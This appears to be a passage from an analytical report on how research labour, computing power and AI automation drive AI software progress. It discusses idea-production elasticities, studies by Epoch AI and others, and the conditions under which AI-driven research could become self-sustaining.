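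In the equation, constant effort produces constant absolute gains when *β* is 1. At 2.4, the value for the whole economy, even the absolute gains shrink. At 0.25, the value for AI software, they grow, although more slowly than the software's efficiency. So people who disagree about whether AI research is getting harder may agree about the facts, because an extra researcher may add a smaller percentage to the efficiency of AI software than in the past, but a larger absolute amount.

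### How well the data support the equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the equation on Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. If growth is steady, *S*^*λ* and *A*^*β* have to grow at the same rate, so the estimate of *λ*/*β* is 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' figure is 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues' more elaborate statistical model gives about 0.25.

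This ratio determines the eventual effect of more researchers. Under these three estimates, permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise productivity by 19 to 25 per cent, close to the 24 per cent in the example. The immediate effect depends only on *λ*, which can't be estimated precisely from the data. MacAskill and Moorhouse took their value of 0.75 for *λ* from Bloom and colleagues, who had assumed it. The immediate 68 per cent jump in the example is therefore much less certain than the eventual gain.

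The data can't separate *λ* from *β* because research effort and productivity both rose so steadily. If a field gets 5 per cent more researchers every year and grows at a constant rate, duplication might be severe while problems hardly get harder, or there might be little duplication while problems get much harder. The two series for the American economy have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data provide about as much information on the separate values of *λ* and *β* as three independent years would.

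Their best estimate of *λ* is 1.33, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. But the standard error is 0.82, so a value well below 1 is also quite possible. In six of 100 random resamplings of the data, *λ* was negative, which would mean that more researchers slow progress.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity at all. This is a serious criticism of the data, but it gives little reason to think that researchers don't matter. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity rose after research budgets increased for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation between two rising trends.

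### Estimates for software

Software is useful to study because researchers can measure its efficiency directly. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured how much less computing power newer versions needed to play as well as older ones. They counted a 100-point gain in a version's chess rating as a doubling of efficiency.

Deciding whose work to count is harder. In 2020 Stockfish suddenly became much more efficient when it adopted a neural-network technique that programmers of shogi, a Japanese board game, had developed. Counting only Stockfish's own contributors would give them credit for other people's research.

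The result can depend heavily on which researchers are counted. Suppose the program's efficiency grows by 16 per cent a year, its own team by 20 per cent, and the number of people working on game-playing programs by 8 per cent. Dividing efficiency growth by the team's growth gives a ratio of 0.8, while dividing it by the wider field's growth gives 2.

Epoch AI, where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked, has made similar estimates for several kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects them. The table shows these estimates along with a figure for the American economy and the rough figure for chips.

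| Field | *λ*/*β* | Eventual effect of doubling the number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| American economy (productivity) | 0.25–0.32 | × 1.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | × 1.7 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | × 2.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | × 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | × 3.0 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | × 11 |
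| Density of computer chips | about 5 | × 32 |

Of these, computer vision is probably the best guide to modern AI. Its estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so doubling the number of researchers might eventually make vision software 1.7 to 5.3 times as efficient. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that the ratio for language models was at least as high.

An earlier study, by Besiroglu in 2020, seems to suggest the opposite. He estimated research effort in several branches of machine learning by counting the different authors who published on each, and compared it with progress on standard tests. He had 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone. Research effort rose a great deal, but the growth rate of progress did not visibly increase.

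These results are compatible. When *β* is above 0, a growing field can need all its new researchers just to maintain its pace, as the chip industry did. Besiroglu's finding is evidence against the idea that adding researchers makes AI progress accelerate, but it doesn't show that progress would have been as fast without the added researchers. Many standard tests also have a maximum score, so progress on them must eventually slow even if the underlying methods keep improving.

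To get from the computer vision estimate to AI software in general, Davidson and Houlden made a series of adjustments:

- They doubled the ratio from 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting.
- They lowered it to 3, because their scenario has no growth in computing power for experiments.
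- They lowered it again to 1.7, because researchers with larger computers can find improvements that work only at the larger scale.
- They ended at 1.2, because they expected returns to worsen by 2030.

Each step is reasonable, but several are guesses, and the intermediate values vary more than threefold. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 relies on an OpenAI estimate that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's method gave a doubling time of nine months for much the same field.

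Some algorithms may also be so close to the best possible that more researchers can't improve them much. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms from across computing, which found that almost half of the types it covered had barely become more efficient on large problems in several decades. About a quarter had doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average.

### Ten thousand people for one year

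Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that adding researchers helps AI progress less than one might think, because many steps in research have to happen one after another. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that 10,000 people researching a subject for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people researching it for ten, though both groups do 10,000 person-years of work.

The same conclusion holds whenever *λ* is below 1. With a *λ* of 0.75, the larger group achieves in one year what the smaller one would achieve in about 5.6 years. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6, the equivalent is about four years.

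But Shulman and Sandberg were thinking of a limit besides duplicated work. Researchers have to design an experiment, run it and wait for the results before they know what to try next. Suppose the smaller group's ten years consist of six years of work that more people could share and four years of waiting for experiments. With ten times as many people, the six years shrink to 0.6 but the waiting stays the same, so the project takes 4.6 years. With a hundred times as many, it still takes just over four. The equation, by contrast, has no upper limit on the speed of progress as the workforce grows, so with a *λ* of 0.75, a million times as many researchers would do a decade's research in less than three hours.

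Trammell makes the same objection to current models of AI progress. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. He proposes that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools for dividing and combining their work. A good simulator, for instance, would let the engineers test many changes at once.

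Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than a shortage of such tools. If so, Shulman and Sandberg's argument matters less for a field that grows by about 10 per cent a year than for one that grows tenfold overnight. A gradually growing field has time to develop shared code, better simulators and new specialisms. A company that doubles its research staff every year might have more trouble keeping them useful. Computing power can also limit progress. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, unlimited AI researchers with fixed computing power could raise the pace only about thirtyfold.

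### How the judgement of 2010 looks now

Sandberg thought the twentyfold growth in computer scientists since 1970, along with far better hardware, had not made AI radically more intelligent. He and Shulman took this as a sign that AI depended on rare insights, which were coming hardly any faster than before. If that was right, they expected progress to be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable.

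AI software has improved quickly and fairly steadily. According to Forethought, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That amounts to a roughly 90,000-fold gain over eleven years. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the slow end of Epoch AI's range, a halving every 14 months, would mean a gain of almost 700-fold. Language models also gained new abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the best models of 2019 as barely coherent. By early 2025, the best models were outscoring people with doctoral training on a set of difficult science questions.

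If the software bottleneck held, Shulman and Sandberg were therefore wrong about the pace of progress, but the number of researchers may not have been the main reason. Computing power grew enormously in the same years, and backpropagation was already 26 years old when Krizhevsky used it to train AlexNet. The history is consistent with two explanations. A small field may have found the important ideas early and been waiting for faster computers, in which case the additional people made little difference. Or the people who joined between 1970 and 2010 may have done useful work whose value only became clear later.

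The twentyfold increase was weak evidence even in 2010, because Sandberg did not say how large a gain would have matched it. Twenty times as many researchers eventually raise the level of technology about 2.5-fold using the ratio for the whole economy, or 36-fold using Davidson and Houlden's ratio for AI software. A 36-fold gain means that a program needs a thirty-sixth of the computing power, which makes it much better but not obviously more intelligent. Most computer scientists also worked on subjects other than AI, such as databases and networks, so the number of AI researchers may have grown by a different amount.

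The comparison between 10,000 people and 1,000 has held up better, though mainly because nobody has tested it. Trammell says economists have barely studied how much research people can usefully do at the same time. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply. The point at which additional agents stop helping would show how far the work can be divided. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, so the result would be a better guide to automated research than to universities.

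### A few exceptional researchers

All these calculations may be counting the wrong people. If a few outstanding researchers make most of the breakthroughs, adding thousands of ordinary ones may achieve very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers, and point to differences in citations and pay. Citations probably exaggerate the gap, since researchers tend to cite papers that are already famous, and the head of a large laboratory gets credit for other people's work.

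In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. The team's size didn't make up for Kasparov's greater ability. But the team had to choose a single move each turn, whereas researchers can try thousands of ideas at once and keep the one that works.

If the most able people join a field first, output per researcher falls as the field grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of what looks like duplication is a fall in researchers' average ability as a larger share of the population goes into research. If that accounts for half the gap between a *λ* of 0.75 and 1, doubling the number of *equally able* researchers would immediately raise the growth rate by about 83 per cent instead of 68.

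The effect of adding researchers depends on where they come from. When higher pay attracts more people to research in a country that already has good universities, many of the newcomers will have previously chosen something else or failed to get a place, and they may be less suited to research on average. When a country such as China builds good universities for the first time, it gives an opportunity to very able people who never had one. The growth of the 2000s was mostly in developing countries, so it may have added more to research than the same increase in rich countries would have.

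If one student in ten thousand has the talent to transform a field, training twice as many students from equally promising backgrounds should produce about twice as many such people. A country can get this effect by educating more children well, but an AI company can't get it by hiring more existing researchers. The effect would take decades to reach AI research, and it would be hard to see in a headcount because a few people would account for most of it.

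Trammell adds that it helps if exceptional people think differently from one another. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with him. He is writing about copies of an AI model, which tend to share biases, but human researchers can have a milder version of the problem. If most new AI researchers learn the same methods at the same few universities and then compete to improve the same kind of model, they will duplicate more of one another's work than a group of the same size with more varied training.

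## How far AI progress depends on researchers and how far on computing power

AI researchers usually need computing power to test new ideas. If a company doubles its research staff but buys no more chips, each researcher can run half as many experiments, so the company may get much less than twice the progress even if nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Companies already use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of models and 90 per cent for runs that never directly became a public product.

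### What payrolls suggest

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give researchers four times as much weight as computing power. Their equation is

output = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8.

*K* is computing power, *L* is the number of people in relevant occupations, and *A* covers everything else. The exponents are elasticities, so a 1 per cent increase in researchers raises output by 0.8 per cent.

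Douglas and Verstyuk infer the 0.8 from the payrolls of American research and development organisations, not from data on AI. These organisations pay about 80 per cent of their value added (what they earn minus what they pay other businesses for supplies) to employees, compared with about 55 per cent in the economy as a whole. To treat this share as an elasticity, which they did not measure directly, they assume that managers hire until one more person adds only as much value as that person costs. If an organisation has a value added of $100 million and a payroll of $80 million, 1 per cent more staff costs $0.8 million and, on this assumption, adds $0.8 million, or 0.8 per cent of output. Douglas and Verstyuk also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that 10 per cent more of both inputs produces 10 per cent more output, so computing power gets the remaining 0.2.

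The payroll share could easily mislead us about AI. Value added leaves out rent paid to other businesses, so a laboratory that rents its computers would have a high payroll share however much it relied on them. Most research organisations also use far less computing power than an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, the elasticity for researchers at AI companies would then be about 0.33. Davidson and Houlden's equal weights lie between this figure and the one based on payroll share.

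| Basis for the weights | Researchers | Computing power | Gain from doubling researchers | Gain from doubling computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll of American research organisations | 0.8 | 0.2 | 74% | 15% |
| Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% | 41% |
| Salaries' share of the cost of training AI models | 0.33 | 0.67 | 26% | 59% |

Constant returns also imply that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If *λ* is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use to allow for duplication, the gains from doubling the number of researchers fall to 39, 23 and 15 per cent.

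### Why computing power can still explain most of the growth

Douglas and Verstyuk nevertheless conclude that cheaper computing has been the main cause of AI progress, because computing power has grown much faster than the number of people. Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power must double five times for output to double once, which takes ten years. This calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers. If that number also grew by 3 per cent a year, output would double in about seven and a half years.

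At recent growth rates, the same arithmetic attributes much more of the growth in output to computing across the whole field than at the leading companies. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and the number of researchers grows by 10 per cent, computing accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, even with an elasticity of only 0.2. At a company whose research staff grows 2.5-fold a year, it accounts for only a quarter.

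Douglas and Verstyuk's equation fits several decades of data on papers and patents fairly well, but AI systems have improved faster than it predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk combined results from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into a single performance index, which doubled every two and a half to three years. They suspect that AI's share of the world's computing power has risen. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. The computing power used to train landmark models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. With an exponent of 0.2, output would then double every two and a half years.

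This fixes the fit for the index but not for papers, as Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge. The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as in Erdil and colleagues' data on the whole economy, everything rose so steadily that many other pairs of weights would probably fit about as well.

### What AI researchers think

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues. One question was how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. Funding and work on datasets came in between.

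The two halvings are different sizes, so this contradicts Douglas and Verstyuk less directly than it appears to. For computing, respondents considered costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would be 32 times cheaper after a decade. Half of that fall on a logarithmic scale would make it only about 5.7 times cheaper (5.7 × 5.7 is about 32), so the same money would then buy less than a fifth as much computing power as it would have otherwise. At that rate, respondents were comparing the loss of half the researchers with the loss of more than four-fifths of the computing power.

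With constant returns, the larger cut does more damage whenever the elasticity for computing power is above about 0.29, so the survey's ranking is compatible with an elasticity for researchers of up to 0.71. The ranking suggests that the elasticity for computing power is higher than Douglas and Verstyuk's figure of 0.2, but not that one per cent more computing power is worth more than one per cent more researchers.

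The five inputs also overlap. Funding pays for both researchers and computers, and researchers produce the algorithms, so the answers can't be added up. Suspiciously many answers were 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some people misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues still thought the fairly even spread across inputs counted against the popular view that cheap computing explains nearly all AI progress.

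AI Impacts, a Californian group, ran a newer round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents now expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. The organisers think that people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. The 2023 survey used the same six venues, so it probably had a similar gap. This is a real weakness in evidence about the roles of researchers and computing power, since people at those companies have the most experience of what happens when a team gets ten times as many chips.

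### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Thought can replace some experiments, since a researcher who plans carefully may need to test two versions of a design instead of ten. But it can't replace all of them, because somebody eventually has to run the design on a computer.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and call its speed of progress 100. The table shows its speed if it hires more researchers but buys no more chips.

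| How the two inputs combine | Elasticity of substitution | 200 researchers | 1,000 researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (the average of the two) | infinite | 150 | 550 | unlimited |
| In between (the square root of their product) | 1 | 141 | 316 | unlimited |
| Complements (the harmonic mean) | 0.5 | 133 | 182 | 200 |
| Strict complements (the smaller of the two) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

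The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a company uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below. The middle two rows hardly differ for a small increase in staff but differ a lot for a tenfold increase, so whether the inputs are substitutes or complements matters less for ordinary growth in the number of researchers than for a sudden, very large increase.

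Douglas and Verstyuk's equation assumes a value of exactly 1, as do Davidson and Houlden's equal weights in the form used above, so neither can show whether a shortage of computing power would cap progress.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the value for AI companies from how the companies split their spending between researchers and computing power. They used data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper while researchers' pay stayed roughly level. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by shifting its spending heavily towards chips.

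The companies did that. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, on the assumption that a useful experiment has to be fairly close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, the value for strict complements.

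An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves, researchers' pay stays the same, and a company gives each researcher four times as much computing power. Computing power per researcher has quadrupled in response to its relative price halving, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the leading models have also become eight times as large. An experiment at that size costs four times as much as before, and each researcher can run half as many. The number of experiments per researcher has halved in response to their relative price quadrupling, so the elasticity is 0.5.

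Whitfill and Wu preferred the version with experiments because accounting for model size changed the result, which it should not have done if the simpler version were right. They said computing power could be a serious bottleneck, but they changed their minds only moderately because the data were poor. Their staff numbers included people who do no research. They knew how computing power was split between research and final training only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied that split to all the companies in every year. They also had to guess many of the salaries. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

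How far AI progress depends on researchers rather than computing power is determined partly by how much they can learn from small experiments, which economists can't tell from company accounts. If a trial with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicts what will happen at full size, researchers can test many ideas. If they can identify useful ideas only at full size, as some evidence suggests, research needs more computing power every time models get larger. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but this helps less if researchers use what they save to train larger models.

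Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they choose between more researchers and more computing power every year.

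### From money to researchers to software

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, covers AI investment in chips, factories and research on hardware and software. It includes adjustment costs, and users can change its assumption about how much progress a given amount of research spending produces. Funding for human researchers increases the amount of research labour, which in turn produces software progress.

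For a worked example, let the elasticity be 0.35 from money to labour and 0.4 from labour to progress. The elasticity of the whole route is

0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14.

Doubling research spending then makes software progress about 10% faster (2^0.14 ≈ 1.10), so work that would have taken ten years takes a little over nine. Doubling the speed of progress through research spending alone would require about 140 times as much spending.

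Both elasticities are uncertain, but earlier evidence gives a reasonable range for each. The doubling of the NIH budget suggests that the elasticity of researcher numbers to funding is 0.2 to 0.3 within a few years, and up to 0.8 seems plausible after a couple of decades. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply an elasticity of software progress to researcher numbers of 0.3, and the highest estimate is Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.8.

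| Elasticity from money to researchers | Researchers to progress: 0.3 | Researchers to progress: 0.4 | Researchers to progress: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% faster | 6% faster | 12% faster |
| 0.35 | 8% faster | 10% faster | 21% faster |
| 0.8 | 18% faster | 25% faster | 56% faster |

In most of these cases, doubling the money speeds up software progress by a quarter or less. The 56 per cent in the corner applies only if the government is patient, universities have room for the students, and research depends mainly on people, and few forecasters would assume all three.

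Spending on computers can have a larger effect than spending on researchers, because a company can buy more chips without waiting for new researchers to be trained. If spending on experimental compute doubles and buys twice as much of it, progress becomes 23 per cent faster, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 from computing power to progress, the same as for researchers. The world can't increase its supply of chips as easily as one company can, so part of a worldwide surge in spending would go into higher chip prices, just as part of a surge in research funding goes into higher pay.

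These calculations hold researcher quality constant and leave out data. *GATE* also treats all improvements in algorithms as a single quantity, without distinguishing those that help small models from those that help large ones. If the most valuable improvements work only in large models, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the table suggests.

### AI systems as research labour

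AI systems now do part of the work human researchers used to do, so the supply of research labour no longer depends only on how many people universities train. The companies that build these systems have published several measures of this change.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, and that the amount of code merged per engineer per day had risen roughly eightfold since 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its "automated research intern" can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher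 a few days. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI figure showing that the share of the company's research computing used by coding systems rose 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and most measure activity instead of progress. Writing eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast, because researchers also do other work. If they spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the same work takes 65 per cent of the original time, 60 for everything else and 5 for code. Research is then only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would be at most about 1.7 times as fast.

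Surveys of productivity suggest gains of a similar size or somewhat larger. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, and a METR trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed programmers down.

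The results of an independent test were less favorable than the companies' figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, the original authors are not neutral judges, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the result fits the idea that AI had sped up the engineering in research more than the rest of it.

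### Whether human numbers matter less

If AI systems can do everything a researcher does, the number of human researchers soon stops mattering much. Suppose a field has 1,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of 9,000 more. Hiring 100 more people then increases the human workforce by 10 per cent but total research labour by only 1 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two guesses for the growth of AI research effort over the next decade, at least 12-fold a year in one scenario and at least 50-fold in another, while the number of human researchers grows by 4 per cent a year. At such rates, people would quickly come to supply a negligible share of research labour.

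If AI systems can do only some of the work, each new researcher becomes more valuable, because they bring judgement that the machines lack and the machines do the rest. In the example where coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time, AI that writes all the code lets each person finish about 1.7 times as much research. Hiring 10 per cent more people still increases the total by 10 per cent, as long as there are enough chips. This is at least consistent with AI companies' willingness to pay enormous salaries while AI writes most of their code.

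AI labour can also respond to spending within weeks, because it needs chips and electricity rather than years of doctoral training. If the elasticity from money to research labour rose from 0.35 to 1, the elasticity from money to software progress would rise from 0.14 to 0.4, and doubling the money would speed up software progress by 32 per cent instead of 10. But AI researchers run on the same chips that experiments need, so a company that starts another thousand AI agents may have to cancel experiments. Easing the shortage of researchers this way could worsen the shortage of computing power.

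### When AI progress would feed itself

Better AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for AI to keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better software > 1.

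They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the effort put into it both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate from past models that each 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points.

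The product exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and raises productivity by 15 per cent. The software eventually becomes about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds 15 × 0.065, or about one more point. That point raises productivity by another 15 per cent, which leads to another point, and so on. If each point raises productivity by more than that, each round of gains is larger than the last.

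Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a gain of about 9 per cent a point, which nobody has observed directly. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). They also assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that range. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure is about 4 per cent a point. Both figures describe people's productivity, and total research effort rises by less because it also depends on computing power.

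At 9 per cent, the loop makes progress faster but can't keep it accelerating. One additional point leads to a little under 0.6 of a point, then about a third of a point, and so on, so the total gain is a little under two and a half points. The loop would multiply the eventual effect of anything else that improves AI, including more human researchers, as long as people still supply a good part of the research effort. A forecaster who believes in a moderately strong loop should therefore expect additional researchers to have more effect on AI than they would without the loop.

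The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is fragile. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, so recent points may have added more. For example, if the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six brought the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last six raised productivity by about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on growth rates that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

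| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |

The top row uses Cunningham and colleagues' values. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold growth for AI software as a whole. If the 10-fold estimate is right, even their 9 per cent would be enough. The bottom row assumes that research effort has grown much faster than they thought, perhaps because companies now run so many coding agents. Companies would then be getting less progress for their effort, and the loop would need a much larger gain per point.

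Their calculation leaves out the money that better models earn, which pays for more computers and so strengthens the loop. It also assumes that better software is as good as more computing power, which could make the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past progress in algorithms brought gains mainly in large models. If so, a sudden improvement in algorithms would not have its full effect until companies had built the computers to use it.

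The loop could also work for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55, but making it a million times as efficient reduces the total only to about 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt" and expect it where AI can check its own work with little time or computing power. For example, when AI tries to make existing models run faster, a program can measure the result at once. A design for a new kind of model is harder to check, because the only convincing test may be a long training run that uses a lot of computing power.

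### The work that still needs people

Evidence is mixed for the common view that AI carries out research while people supply the "taste", meaning a sense of which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which researchers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had only matched people. AI's judgement therefore seems to be improving too, at least for decisions that somebody can score afterwards.

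People still set the direction of AI research. OpenAI says people choose its research priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed human help. People also judge whether a finished result is sound, as the researchers who wrote the two papers did for Kirgis and colleagues, and they find faults in complicated systems. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on tests that involve improving a program's speed or score, but the models often fail at difficult debugging. A person who works out why a training run on ten thousand chips keeps failing may therefore stay valuable for longer than one who writes the code for it.

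All of this work calls for experience. A new graduate who would once have spent two years writing routine code for a senior researcher has less to offer now, while the senior researcher can direct a dozen AI agents. Ten thousand more beginners would probably add less to AI progress in 2026 than in 2020, while a few hundred more experienced researchers could well add more. But experienced researchers mostly developed their judgement by doing routine work. If companies stop hiring beginners to do it, the supply of experienced people could shrink some years later, and AI systems may or may not be able to replace them by then.
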